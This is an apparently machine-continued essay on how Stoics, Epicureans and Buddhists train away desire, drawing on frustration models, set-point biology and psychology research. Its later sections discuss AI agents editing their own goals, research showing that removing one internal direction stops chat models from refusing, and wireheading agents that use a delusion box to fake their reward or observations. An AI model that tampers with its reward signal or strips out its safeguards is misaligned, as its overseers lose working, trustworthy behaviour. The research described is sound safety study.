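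Stoic teaching takes repeated practice to absorb. In *Discourses*, Epictetus told pupils to start as soon as they left the house in the morning and to question themselves about everyone they saw. If they met a man mourning his child, they should ask whether death is up to us, answer that it isn't, and dismiss the thought that something bad had happened. If they met a governor, they should ask the same question about his office. Epictetus complained that his pupils woke up a little in the classroom but still called the consul happy and the exile wretched once they went out.

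He also thought the training had to follow an order. A pupil should work first on desires and aversions, next on acting as he ought, and only then on securing his judgments, so that he accepts no appearance without examining it, even when asleep, drunk or depressed. He said the philosophers of his day neglected the first two tasks and spent their time on logical puzzles belonging to the third.

Another exercise prepares the pupil for things to go wrong by giving him a second goal, one that other people can't frustrate. Epictetus says that before a pupil goes to the public baths, he should picture people splashing, shoving, swearing and stealing. He should then remind himself that he wants both to bathe and to keep his will in accordance with nature. If someone steals his clothes, his bath may be spoiled, but he can still achieve the second goal by not losing his temper.

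Stoic training becomes less comfortable as more is at stake. Epictetus suggests starting with a favourite jug and reminding yourself that it is a jug, so that you won't be upset when it breaks. He then tells parents to remind themselves, while kissing their child, that they are kissing a human being, so that they won't be disturbed if the child dies.

The Stoics held that externals are indifferent, neither good nor bad, but that people still have reasons to act. They called some indifferent things, such as health, "preferred", meaning that it is reasonable to choose them although having them does not make anyone happier. Epictetus told beginners to give up desire completely for the time being, and to pursue things only lightly and "with exceptions". Scholars usually call this last condition reservation. Someone who sets out on a journey with reservation intends to arrive if nothing prevents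 it, and so is not committed to an outcome that isn't up to them.

Chrysippus, the third head of the Stoic school, explained how to choose among indifferent things. Epictetus reports in *The Discourses of Epictetus, with the Encheridion and Fragments* that Chrysippus said he would choose whatever best preserved his natural condition as long as the future was uncertain. But if he knew he was fated to be ill, he would move towards illness, just as a foot that could think would step into mud if the body needed to cross it.

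So a Stoic changes a desire to fit the facts, as Pythocles did, but only once those facts are settled. Anna should search for specialists if that can raise her friend's chance of recovery, but if her friend dies anyway, she should no longer wish that things had gone differently. *The Handbook* similarly advises wishing for things to happen as they do happen.

This still leaves a Stoic with much to do. In *How magnanimity is consistent with care*, a chapter of the *Discourses*, Epictetus compares life to a ball game. Good players don't think of the ball as good or bad, but they throw and catch it with great care. Someone planning a voyage should likewise choose the captain, the crew and the day carefully, but a storm at sea is the captain's job to handle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epictetus (55–135 C.E.)* describes this attitude as responding intelligently to one's own needs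 and to one's duties as a sociable being, while wholly accepting whatever fate brings.

Epictetus also tells of a woman who wanted to send a month's provisions to Gratilla, whom the emperor Domitian had banished. When someone warned her that Domitian would confiscate them, she replied that she would rather have him take them all than not send them. Presumably she hoped the food would arrive, but she could not accept failing to try.

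### Buddhism: from feeling to craving

The Pali word taṇhā, usually translated as craving, literally means thirst. The Buddha told five ascetics that craving is the origin of suffering, in the discourse that Buddhist tradition regards as his first. He used "suffering" to mean illness, ageing and death, but also putting up with what one dislikes, losing what one likes, and not getting what one wants.

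The Buddha named three kinds of craving: for sensual pleasure, for existence and for non-existence. Because longing to be annihilated is itself a craving, it is part of the problem and does not cure it.

Other early discourses explain craving as one link in a chain of twelve conditions, known as dependent origination, that begins with ignorance and ends with ageing and death. The middle links are especially important for training. When a sense organ meets an object, the contact produces a feeling, which here means only that the experience is pleasant, painful or neither. Feeling leads to craving for the pleasant experience to continue or the painful one to stop. Craving strengthens into clinging to pleasures, opinions, rules and rituals, or an idea of oneself. On the traditional view, clinging leads to further rebirth, and so to further suffering.

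Suppose someone insults a monk, and he finds the words unpleasant. He wants them to stop and the speaker to be sorry, and he is soon defending an idea of himself as a person who deserves more respect. The training is meant to prevent these reactions, but not the unpleasant feeling itself. In another discourse, the Buddha compares an untrained person in pain to a man hit by two darts, the pain itself and then his distress about it. A trained disciple is hit only by the first. Epicurus, by contrast, counted bodily pain itself as a failure to reach the goal, although he thought a wise person could bear it fairly easily.

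The Buddhist procedure for ending craving is the eightfold path: right view, intention, speech, action, livelihood, effort, mindfulness and concentration. People practise all eight together, but the parts support each other in a rough order. Someone who does not lie or steal has less to regret and can sit quietly. Concentration steadies the mind and brings a pleasure that does not depend on the senses, which makes sensual pleasures easier to give up. Mindfulness lets the meditator notice a feeling as it comes and goes, before it leads to craving.

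Concentration can suppress craving for a while, but the chain that leads to craving begins with ignorance, so ending craving for good requires insight. Meditators have to see for themselves that the things they cling to are impermanent, cannot give lasting satisfaction and are not the self. Buddhists agree with the Greeks that desire rests on a mistake, but they think much of the mistake is in how people think of themselves.

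All this takes effort, and effort seems to require desire. The early texts define right effort partly as arousing chanda, a desire to act, to get rid of bad states of mind and develop good ones. In one discourse, a brahmin called Uṇṇābha objects that a person who used desire to get rid of desire would never finish. Ānanda, the Buddha's attendant, asks him whether he had wanted to come to the park where they were talking, and whether that desire ended when he arrived. Uṇṇābha agrees that it did. Ānanda says that a monk's desire for liberation ends in the same way.

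Buddhist teachers often summarise this by saying that taṇhā is bad and chanda is good. The early vocabulary is less consistent. In Ānanda's conversation, chanda means both the desire the monk wants to get rid of and the desire he uses to do it. The modern Thai monk P. A. Payutto distinguishes the two kinds of desire by their aims. Someone moved by taṇhā wants a pleasant feeling for themselves, while someone moved by wholesome chanda wants a thing to be done well or a person to flourish. A cook might season a soup because he wants praise or because he wants it to be good. On this account, the training should remove only the first motive.

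The Buddha's life, as the early texts tell it, suggests that compassion can still move a person to act after craving has ended. After his awakening he had no craving left, and at first he was inclined not to teach, because he expected that people wouldn't understand and that the effort would tire him. He then looked at the world with compassion, changed his mind, and taught for the remaining forty-five years of his life.

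### Which of them wanted calm for its own sake

All three schools promise calm, so we can't tell from the promise alone whether calm is the final goal. It helps to look for places where a teacher considers cases in which a person could have calm or something else, but not both.

Epicurus openly values moderation, science and justice for the peace of mind they bring, so his is a very clear case of an inner-state goal. He says we would have no fault to find with profligate people if their pleasures really removed their fears and taught them to limit their desires. People would have had no need to study nature, he says, if they had never been frightened by the sky or by death and had understood the limits of pain and desire. He thinks even injustice is bad only because the unjust person lives in fear of being caught.

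Friendship is the one complication. According to the manuscripts of the *Vatican Sayings*, Epicurus said that every friendship is "an excellence in itself", though it begins in mutual advantage. Many editors accept a correction by the nineteenth-century scholar Hermann Usener, under which the saying calls every friendship worth choosing for itself. If the correction is right, Epicurus may have had a second final goal that depends on other people.

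Another saying points the other way. In it, the wise man would die for a friend, because betraying him would trouble the rest of his own life. But editors have filled a gap in the middle of this text by guesswork, and Saint-Andre is suspicious of the result. The evidence about friendship is too uncertain to outweigh what Epicurus says plainly elsewhere.

The Stoic case is harder. In *Of a Happy Life*, Seneca answers an opponent who says that the Stoics practise virtue only because they hope to get pleasure from it. He compares pleasure to the flowers that come up in a field ploughed for corn, which are nice to look at but are not why the farmer did the work. Seneca is talking about pleasure, but Stoics usually see calm as a by-product of virtue too. They hold that virtue is the only good, and that a virtuous person is calm because they have no false beliefs to upset them.

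Epictetus often seems to treat calm as the goal. When a little oil is spilled or some wine stolen, he advises his pupils to tell themselves that this is the price of tranquillity. He says it is better to starve free from grief and fear than to live in plenty and be disturbed. In another lecture, which Baker (2024) discusses in *The Discourses of Epictetus with Running Commentary*, he asks what the work of virtue is, and the answer is "Serenity." He says that if he had to be deceived into learning that external things are nothing to us, he would accept the deception for the sake of a serene life.

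Baker explains the lecture by saying that virtue is the only object of desire that luck cannot affect, so pursuing it gives us the best chance of becoming calm. On that reading, virtue seems to be a means to calm, which would bring Epictetus's view closer to Epicurus's.

However, the deception he would accept would lead him to something he already believes to be true, and he then praises Chrysippus for showing that the beliefs that bring serenity are not false. He doesn't say that he would accept calm that came with false beliefs about what is good.

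When Epictetus is not offering calm as a reward, he judges people by how they act. He says that most people will congratulate a man who escapes conviction by behaving badly, but someone who understands such things will do the opposite. The man's relief would not make up for how he got it. Epictetus also judges the woman who sent food to Gratilla by what she did, and nobody mentions how she felt. The most plausible reading is that he recommended virtue to anxious students by saying it would make them calm, but did not think calm was what made virtue worth having.

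The Stoic goal is still an inner state by the definition used so far, because virtue is a condition of a person's will. The woman has achieved virtue even if Domitian eats the provisions. But the state Stoics aim for is being good, with calm as a by-product, and this limits which desires a Stoic can give up. An Epicurean could in principle give up any concern that caused more disturbance than it prevented. A Stoic who stopped caring for her father because he was upsetting would have failed, since Epictetus counts fulfilling such relationships as part of having a good will.

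The early Buddhist goal is an inner state, but that state is the end of craving rather than calm. According to the early discourses, before his awakening the Buddha studied with two teachers who showed him how to reach extremely peaceful states of concentration. He mastered both methods but left both teachers because the states did not end craving.

Sāriputta, one of the Buddha's chief disciples, defined nirvana as the destruction of greed, hatred and delusion. Later Buddhist schools disagreed about what nirvana is. Theravāda scholars came to regard it as an unconditioned reality that the mind comes to know, while the Sautrāntikas regarded it as only an absence. On either account, a monk reaches it only when his own craving ends. A monk who feels perfectly peaceful and wrongly thinks his craving has ended will, on the traditional view, be born again.

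The Mahāyāna, a movement that developed within Buddhism from around the first century BC, gave many followers a different final goal. A bodhisattva vows to become a Buddha in order to free all other beings from suffering. This goal is world-directed because it concerns the inner states of others, not the bodhisattva's own. Bodhisattvas still train to overcome craving because it gets in the way of helping others, so they do many of the same exercises as monks who want their own liberation.

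The eighth-century Indian monk Śāntideva, whose *Way of the Bodhisattva* is the best-known guide to this training, does not always measure success by what happens to others. He argues that perfect generosity cannot mean having ended poverty, because earlier Buddhas perfected generosity and there are still poor people. It must therefore be a readiness to give everything away. The woman who sent food to Gratilla had a similar attitude. But generosity is only one of the virtues a bodhisattva needs, and Śāntideva's larger aim does depend on what happens to others. He prays to remain for as long as space and living beings remain, to dispel the suffering of the world, which his own inner peace could not achieve while anyone else was still suffering.

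## What limits a mind's power to set its own wants

All three schools held that unwanted desires rest on mistaken beliefs. If so, it is puzzling that correcting these desires takes years of training, since someone who learns that a restaurant has closed usually stops wanting to eat there the same evening.

In *Painful intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Aapo Hyvärinen suggests an explanation that treats mental suffering as an error signal, like the one a learning program computes when things turn out worse than it predicted. He then asks what goes into the signal and which parts a person could change.

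### The frustration equation

In the chapter *Overview of the causes and mechanisms*, Hyvärinen multiplies four terms:

frustration = perceived shortfall × certainty × attention × (number of replays + 1)

The perceived shortfall is the reward the agent expected minus the reward it thinks it got, or zero if it got more than expected. Certainty is how sure the agent is of that perception, from 0 to 1. Attention is how much the agent notices the shortfall and how seriously it takes the shortfall. The last term counts the original disappointment and each time the agent later remembers or imagines it.

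Suppose a salesman thinks he has an even chance of getting a bonus worth 20 or nothing, so his expected reward is 10. The firm has a bad year and gives everyone 6 instead. He is certain that he has lost out, gives the matter his full attention, and goes over it four more times on the way home. The numbers are invented to show how the terms combine, and Hyvärinen doesn't claim that anyone can measure suffering this precisely.

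| What the salesman changes | Calculation | Frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (10 − 6) × 1 × 1 × 5 | 20 |
| He had put his chances at 40% | (8 − 6) × 1 × 1 × 5 | 10 |
| He is only half sure that he has lost out | (10 − 6) × 0.5 × 1 × 5 | 10 |
| He gives it half as much attention | (10 − 6) × 1 × 0.5 × 5 | 10 |
| He goes over it once instead of four times | (10 − 6) × 1 × 1 × 2 | 8 |
| All of these | (8 − 6) × 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 | 1 |

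Because the terms multiply, modest reductions in several of them together remove most of the frustration, and reducing any one to zero removes all of it. If the salesman had expected 6 or less, he could have thought about the bonus all night without being frustrated.

Expected reward is the chance of getting something multiplied by how good it would be. Another chapter, *Reprogramming the brain to reduce suffering*, matches Stoic and Buddhist exercises to these two factors. If the salesman reflected on how little he controls, he would lower his estimate of his chances. If he reflected that money never satisfies anyone for long, he would value the bonus less. If he valued it at 16 instead of 20, his expected reward would also fall to 8.

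A man who missed out on a bigger bonus becomes less certain that he has lost anything when he remembers that the money might have kept him in a job he ought to leave. Hyvärinen connects this with the Mahāyāna teaching of emptiness, which he reads partly as a warning that our perceptions and categories are unreliable. Similarly, in statistics, a well-designed learning program makes smaller corrections when its data are noisy.

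Meditation lowers the other two terms, according to *Retraining neural networks by meditation*. Concentrating on the breath leaves the salesman less room to replay the bonus in his mind, so the number of replays falls. With more practice, he may be able to observe his annoyance and recognise it as a passing thought. Hyvärinen assumes that he then pays less attention to the shortfall itself.

The salesman could also try to get a bigger bonus, which is what most people would try first. Hyvärinen thinks this is unreliable, because people compete for much of what they want and soon come to expect whatever they get. After a bonus of 10 this year, the salesman might expect 12 next year.

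The equation has a weakness as an account of wanting less, because expecting little is different from wanting little. Anna might expect her friend to die and still be heartbroken when it happened. A depressed person may expect nothing good and suffer anyway. In *Recapitulating and unifying interventions*, Hyvärinen deals with depression by adding a second comparison, between how much reward a person gets over the long run and how much they think they should get. Someone who lowers their expectations but keeps that standard will still be disappointed with their life. The standard is closer to what we ordinarily call a want than the expectation is, and it may be harder to lower. Hyvärinen also treats giving up a desire altogether as a separate method, since without the desire there is nothing to fall short of.

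### Why a decision is not enough

The salesman may sincerely agree that bonuses are unpredictable and still feel disappointed when he opens the envelope. Hyvärinen explains this by distinguishing two systems in the brain. One uses verbal reasoning and can revise beliefs quickly. The other consists of neural networks that unconsciously compute expected rewards and shortfalls, and that learn through small adjustments over many examples.

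These networks do not process the meaning of the word "impermanent". Repeating it may slowly build an association, but vividly imagining a loss works somewhat better. Hyvärinen suggests that meditation is more efficient because the meditator watches breaths and pleasant feelings end, which is the kind of sensory data the networks learn from. They still need a lot of this data.

Some desires also resist reasoning because they act too quickly. Hyvärinen calls these desires "hot" and compares them to the interrupts that make a computer stop its current task and attend to something urgent. A person may start eating chocolate before thinking of a good argument against it. Because deliberate control is often too slow, meditators practise noticing an urge and not acting on it until this becomes a habit.

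Hyvärinen points out that limits on how quickly the brain changes help stop new experiences from overwriting old ones. Faster learning would be convenient, but the networks might then forget faster too. A person who could drop any desire after one persuasive lecture could presumably lose a useful one the same way.

### Hunger and set points

Bodily needs are harder to change by reasoning than the desire for a bonus. A standard way to describe them is by a set point, a level that the body tends to maintain, such as a temperature of about 37°C. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin used set points to explain what makes an outcome rewarding.

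In the simplest version of their model, an animal has one internal quantity, such as its energy reserves. Its drive, *D*, is the distance between the current level and the set point. If the set point is 10 and the level is 6, the drive is 4. The reward for an action is how much it reduces the drive, so a meal that raises the level from 6 to 9 has a reward of 3. Once the level is 10, eating two more units of food increases the drive by 2, so the reward is −2. The full model combines several quantities, such as energy, water and temperature, and can give the same mouthful a larger reward when the animal is hungrier.

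Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximizes these rewards over time also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point, provided that it discounts the future. In the notation used earlier for the chess program, with γ as the discount factor, the total reward works out as:

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal cannot change D₀, the drive it starts with, so it can get more reward only by making its later drives smaller. Without discounting, the rewards would add up to the first drive minus the last one, and how long the animal went hungry in between would make no difference.

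The formula also shows why moving the set point would be attractive. If the hungry animal could lower its set point from 10 to 6 and measure all later drives from there, every later drive would be zero as long as its level stayed at 6. Its total reward would then be 4, the maximum possible. The animal would be doing what the hedonistic chess program does when it adopts "return 1".

But the level would not stay at 6, because a living body uses energy. When it fell to 5, the animal would be hungry again and would have to find food or lower the set point once more. If it always lowered the set point, it would never be hungry for long, but within a few days its level would fall to 2 and it would starve to death.

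No animal we know of can change its wants at will, probably because animals that could switch off their hunger would have left fewer descendants than animals that had to go and eat. Hyvärinen makes the more general point that our rewards did not evolve to make us happy, and that we can't decide we have had enough of them.

Bodies change their own set points when this helps an animal survive or reproduce. A fever, for example, raises the temperature the body defends. David Sherry, Nicholas Mrosovsky and Jerry Hogan (1980), in *Weight loss and anorexia during incubation in birds*, studied junglefowl hens, which eat very little while sitting on eggs and lose weight even with food beside the nest. The researchers took food away from some hens for a time, which made them lighter still. When the researchers returned the food, these hens ate more, but only until they reached the reduced weight normal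 for that stage of incubation. Their bodies were defending a lower weight, so the hens had not been resisting hunger for the sake of their eggs. The lower set point helped because leaving the nest to eat would have put the eggs at risk.

People can now change their appetites by outside means, such as drugs. In *Effects of once-weekly semaglutide on appetite, energy intake, control of eating, food preference and body weight in subjects with obesity* (2017), John Blundell and colleagues gave 30 adults with obesity twelve weeks of semaglutide and twelve weeks of a placebo, in random order and without telling them which was which. When allowed to eat as much as they liked, the participants ate about 24% less on the drug, and they reported less hunger and fewer cravings. They wanted food less because the drug had acted on their bodies, not because an argument had persuaded them that food was unimportant,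 and they would need a continuing supply of the drug to maintain the effect.

### What happens when people give up goals

Most human goals are less rigid than hunger, and psychologists have studied what happens when people adjust them. In *Changing the world and changing the self* (1982), a review of earlier research, Fred Rothbaum, John Weisz and Samuel Snyder called changing the world to fit one's wishes "primary control" and changing oneself to fit the world "secondary control". Psychologists had usually interpreted passive or withdrawn behaviour as a sign that someone had given up on control. Rothbaum and colleagues argued that such people are often seeking secondary control. A student who expects to fail an exam, for example, may be protecting himself from disappointment, much as the salesman would by expecting a small bonus.

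In *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals* (2003), Carsten Wrosch, Michael Scheier and colleagues tested whether giving up goals they can't reach helps people. They asked participants how easily they let go of such goals, how easily they take up new ones, and how they felt about their lives. The three studies included 115 undergraduates, 120 younger and older adults, and 45 parents, some of whom had a child with cancer. People who found it easier to let goals go or to find new ones tended to report higher well-being.

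The samples were small, and later research suggests that the benefit of letting go is modest. In *Goal adjustment capacities and quality of life* (2020), Meaghan Barlow, Wrosch and Jennifer McGrath combined results from 31 samples. The correlation with quality of life was about 0.08 for giving up unattainable goals and 0.19 for taking up new ones, so ease of giving up accounts for less than 1% of the differences in quality of life between people. Ease of giving up was linked more closely to feeling less bad than to feeling good. Epicurus would have predicted roughly this pattern, but with a much larger effect.

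Among people at risk of depression, by contrast, those who gave up goals more easily had slightly more depressive symptoms. Perhaps they gave up goals they could have reached, or had nothing to replace them with. These studies can't establish cause and effect, since they mostly measured people's general tendencies and did not assign anyone to give up a goal. Being content may also make it easier to give up goals.

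There is better evidence that training can reduce craving. *Mindfulness-Oriented Recovery Enhancement vs Supportive Group Therapy for Co-occurring Opioid Misuse and Chronic Pain in Primary Care* (Eric Garland and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial of 250 people with chronic pain who were misusing their prescribed opioids. About half spent eight weekly sessions learning to meditate, reinterpret upsetting events and savour ordinary pleasures. The others had group therapy of the same length, in which they talked about their problems.

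Nine months after treatment, 45% of those still taking part in the mindfulness group had stopped misusing opioids, compared with 24% in group therapy. The mindfulness group also reported less craving in daily life. The comparison with group therapy makes it unlikely that a therapist's attention or other patients' company explains the whole difference.

The trial doesn't show that meditation alone was responsible, and many participants had dropped out by then. Those who benefited still wanted things. Part of the treatment encouraged them to enjoy other things more, which fits the finding that people do better when they replace a goal than when they only abandon it.

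### Trying to be calm

Some states become harder to reach the more one wants them, as people find when they try hard to fall asleep. If calm is one of these states, wanting it could keep an agent from becoming calm, even if the agent had full control over its other wants.

Philosophers have mostly discussed the desire to stop desiring as a puzzle about Buddhism. In *A Solution to the Paradox of Desire in Buddhism*, A. L. Herman argues that a person with this desire has only exchanged one desire for another. The new desire, and any it leads to, are of the same kind as those he wanted to be rid of, so he cannot succeed. Herman thinks this is useful to know, because a practitioner who fully understands that he can do nothing lets go of the goal, and letting go is what he was after.

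In *There Is No Paradox of Desire in Buddhism*, Wayne Alt argues that the desire to end desire is a kind of desire, but it doesn't follow that desire can't be eliminated. Whales and elephants are kinds of mammal, and that doesn't show that mammals can't be eliminated. For the paradox to hold, Herman would need to show that the desire to end desire can't be eliminated. Alt thinks it can, because satisfying a desire gets rid of it. Someone with a hundred desires who adds the desire to lose them will have 101 for a while, which Alt compares to bending one's knees in order to jump.

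Ānanda had given the brahmin much the same answer in *To Uṇṇābha the Brahman*, when he said that the desire to reach the park ends on arrival. The example of hunger supports Alt's qualification that, if needs count as desires, people can certainly never get rid of all their desires.

Herman replied to Alt, as did John Visvader, whose earlier article Alt had also criticised. In *Ah, but there is a paradox of desire in Buddhism*, Herman complained that Alt had misstated their views. Visvader, in *Reply to Wayne Alt's "There is no paradox of desire in Buddhism"* (1980), accepted that adding a desire can sometimes help a person give up all desires. But he thought it naive to suppose that the last desire will simply disappear when the others have gone, because the habit of mind that produced them is still there.

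David Webster, who reviews the exchange in *The Philosophy of Desire in the Buddhist Pali Canon*, thinks both sides had too simple an idea of desire. The early texts don't condemn all wanting, so a monk may not have to give up his wish to be free. Webster also asks whether, on Herman's account, the practitioner would have to desire to let go.

Alt seems to be right that there is no contradiction. The practical difficulty that Visvader raises is more serious. A person walking to a park doesn't get farther from it by checking whether he has arrived, but someone who keeps checking whether he is calm has to compare how he feels with how he wants to feel, and if he falls short, he has something new to be upset about.

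Iris Mauss, Maya Tamir and colleagues (2011) found an effect of this kind with happiness, in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Unhappy?* In their first study, of 59 women, those who valued happiness more were less happy, but only if their lives were fairly free of stress. In the second, of 69 women, some read an article about the importance of being happy, while the rest read a similar article about making accurate judgments. They then watched a happy or a sad film. Among those who saw the happy film, the women who had read about happiness enjoyed it less, apparently because they were disappointed with how they felt. The article made no such difference to women who saw the sad film, presumably because they didn't expect to feel happy while watching it.

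These were small studies of American women, and the pattern is not universal. In *Culture shapes whether the pursuit of happiness predicts higher or lower well-being* (2015), Brett Ford and colleagues found that students who were keener to be happy had lower well-being in the United States but higher well-being in Russia and East Asia. They found no clear relation in Germany.

In *Unpacking the pursuit of happiness* (2024), which draws on data from 1,815 people, Felicia Zerwas, Ford and colleagues separated two attitudes that the earlier questionnaire had combined: seeing happiness as an important goal and worrying about whether one is happy enough. Only the worry was associated with lower well-being. In daily diaries, people who worried this way felt worse about their own feelings, even during pleasant events.

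None of this research was about tranquillity, but if its findings apply there too, a person can safely want to be calm as long as they don't keep checking how calm they are.

The Pyrrhonists, ancient sceptics who named themselves after Pyrrho of Elis, thought they had found a way to become calm without aiming at it. Our main source for them is Sextus Empiricus, who wrote around AD 200. At the start of *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, he distinguishes the Pyrrhonists, who are still looking for the truth, from people who think they have found it, including Epicurus and the Stoics, and from people who think nobody can find it.

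According to Sextus, the typical sceptic took up philosophy because he was troubled by conflicting opinions and hoped to become calm by finding out which were true. He found the arguments on each side equally strong and could not decide between them. When he stopped trying to decide, he unexpectedly became calm.

Sextus compares the skeptic to the painter Apelles, who kept failing to paint the foam on a horse. Apelles gave up and threw his brush-cleaning sponge at the picture, and the mark it made looked just like foam.

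Sextus thinks the sceptic becomes calm because he no longer believes that anything is good or bad by nature. People who believe that some things are good or bad by nature are upset when they lack what they think good, and afraid of losing it when they have it. Sextus doesn't claim that suspending judgment can stop anyone feeling cold or thirsty, only that it spares them the further thought that being cold is terrible. For unavoidable suffering, he therefore promises moderation instead of calm.

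It is hard to see how Apelles could have made the foam by accident twice. Once he knew what the sponge could do, he would throw it to get the foam and be annoyed when he missed. Sextus's readers were in the same position, because he had told them that suspending judgment would bring tranquillity. *Skepticism* quotes his definition of scepticism as an ability to set appearances and judgments against each other, with tranquillity as the eventual result. That sounds more like a technique than an accident. A student who hopes to feel better by collecting arguments until both sides balance may no longer be looking for the truth.

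Hyvärinen describes a way to pursue calm without relying on accident. He warns that meditators easily develop an aversion to their own aversions, which makes things worse. They need a habit like the one that keeps us upright when we walk. We would rather not fall, and we constantly correct our balance, but we don't walk in fear of stumbling. On this account, a beginner probably has to want to be calm, but the wanting becomes unnecessary as the habit forms.

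### An agent that can edit its own code

Several of these limits apply only to creatures like us. A program with access to its own code could in principle drop a desire in a fraction of a second, without waiting for slow networks to learn from thousands of breaths. It also wouldn't need to keep checking whether it was calm. If it deleted the wish to be rid of its wants in the same step as the wants themselves, it would have no desires left.

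Whether an AI could change its own wants in practice depends on how it stores them. The chess program described earlier has its goal in a separate function, so replacing the function replaces the goal, but a neural network has no such function. Hyvärinen observes that an AI might not know which of its many connections to change, and that changing them might damage something useful. He suggests that even an AI might do better to feed itself carefully chosen data and wait, which is roughly what he thinks meditators do.

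Researchers who edit language models have had mixed results. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the internal activity of 13 chat models when they received harmful and harmless requests. In each model they found a single pattern of activity, and removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, with little effect on its other abilities. A tendency to refuse is a disposition produced by training, though not quite a want, and the researchers removed it without retraining the model.

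The results for factual knowledge were less encouraging. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues found that knowing which layer of a model appeared to store a fact gave almost no guidance about which layer to edit to change it. In both cases, people edited the model from outside with tools built for the purpose. A model editing itself would also have to judge the result with the mind it had just altered.

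A mind with better access to its own workings would still face a trade-off between comfort and learning. In the *Epilogue* to his book, Hyvärinen imagines a drug that removes all error signals in the brain and, as a side effect, prevents people from learning new associations with reward. A program could easily make the equivalent change to itself. It would never be frustrated again, but it would also stop learning from disappointment, which would be a problem if its surroundings changed and it still needed something from them.

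Changing a want also doesn't provide what the want was for. Suppose a robot recharges whenever its battery falls below a target level. If it can rewrite the target, it can keep lowering it to match the present charge instead of recharging. It will always meet its target, but its battery will still run out. A designer who needs the robot to do a job therefore has good reason to prevent it from rewriting the target.

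## How artificial agents can produce their own satisfaction signal

A robot that lowers its charging target has changed what it wants. It could instead keep the target and tamper with its battery gauge, so that the gauge reads full while the battery runs down. This is called wireheading, after an experiment on rats.

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats send a small current through them by pressing a bar. When the electrode was in certain parts of the brain, the rats pressed the bar again and again. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) traces the term "wireheading" to rats that neglected eating to do this. Food normally both nourishes an animal and feels rewarding, but the current gave the rats the reward without the nourishment.

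A few people have had similar devices. In the 1960s the psychiatrist Robert Heath, whose experiments many people now condemn as unethical, gave patients buttons that stimulated different parts of their brains. One man pressed one button far more than the others, though he didn't find it the most pleasant. He said it almost brought back a memory, and he kept pressing it to try to recall the memory fully. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode in her brain to treat chronic pain. She stimulated herself for much of the day, neglected her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged others to keep the device from her, then soon demanded it back.

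The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues distinguish wanting something (being drawn to it and working to get it) from liking it (enjoying it). The two usually go together, but experiments can separate them. Rats with almost no dopamine will not look for food, yet they lick their lips as usual when someone puts sugar in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine work harder for sweet food but show no sign of enjoying it more.

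A rat might press a bar thousands of times for bursts of current without ever being content. If each burst mainly makes it want another, the rat is more like Parfit's addict, who wakes every morning wanting an injection, than like Epicurus, who is content after eating his bread. Its behaviour shows that the current keeps it pressing, but not that it has reached a state it was aiming for.

### The delusion box

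We can avoid this uncertainty by imagining an agent and stipulating what it wants. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagine a device called the delusion box. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, which the agent can program to change those observations in any way. At first the box changes nothing. The idealised agents consider every computable world consistent with their observations so far and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the box a precise analogy to the rats' bar when the agent seeks reward, and a natural way to extend the idea to agents that have no reward signal.

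Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents would use the box. They call their results "statements" and don't claim that all the supporting arguments are rigorous proofs.

Statement 1 concerns a reinforcement learning agent, which tries to collect as much numerical reward as possible. The reward is between 0 and 1 and arrives as part of each observation, so the agent can program the box to output a reward of 1 at every step, whatever is happening outside.

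The agent may not be sure that there is a box. Let P(DB) be the probability it gives to there being one, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. An attempt to use the box is worth at least P(DB), even if the attempt earns nothing in a world without a box. Honest work is worth at most P(DB) × r̄ + (1 − P(DB)), even if it would earn the full reward in a world without a box. Using the box is certainly better once the smallest value of trying it exceeds the largest value of honest work, which happens when:

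P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄)

If the agent expects an honest reward of 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or two thirds. At a credence of 70%, using the box is worth at least 0.7 and honest work at most 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. The agent may switch sooner, because every assumption in the calculation favours honest work. An agent that expects an honest reward of 0.9 might not switch until it is about 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as sure as it needs to be.

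The goal-seeking agent in Statement 2 gets its utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and that utility halves with each step of delay. Suppose its goal is to see a finished house. Building one takes ten steps, but the box could produce the same observations in three. Because building is so much slower, Ring and Orseau's formula implies that the agent will use the box once its credence that the box exists exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, which is less than 1%.

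Statement 3 is about an agent whose goal is to predict its next observation correctly. It programs the box to show something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros, and is then never wrong. The agent makes fewer wrong predictions in learning that the box exists than it would in learning how the whole world works, so it discovers the shortcut before it has learned to predict the world.

The agent in Statement 4 wants knowledge, which for Ring and Orseau means observations that rule out as many possible worlds as they can. Since the agent writes the box's output itself, it learns nothing from the box except that the box exists. Ring and Orseau conclude that the best possible agent of this kind will not use the box consistently.

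They say that the other agents are interested only in "some inner value", whereas the knowledge-seeker is interested in the world. But having knowledge is arguably also a condition of the agent. If so, the knowledge-seeker has an inner-state goal that it can't achieve by deceiving itself, because knowledge depends on contact with the world. An agent that only wanted to *feel* well informed could get that feeling from the box.

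The reward-seeker can overwrite its reward and still see everything else, while the goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace what they see and so blind themselves. Blindness would matter little to agents that nothing could harm. Ring and Orseau also consider agents that the environment can destroy, and in that case the reward-seeker behaves like an agent that wants only to survive.

None of these agents changes its goal, so the foresight that kept the realistic chess program from adopting "return 1" doesn't stop them. A reward-seeker that uses the box still wants reward afterwards, and it gets as much as it can.

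### Computing utility from a model of the world

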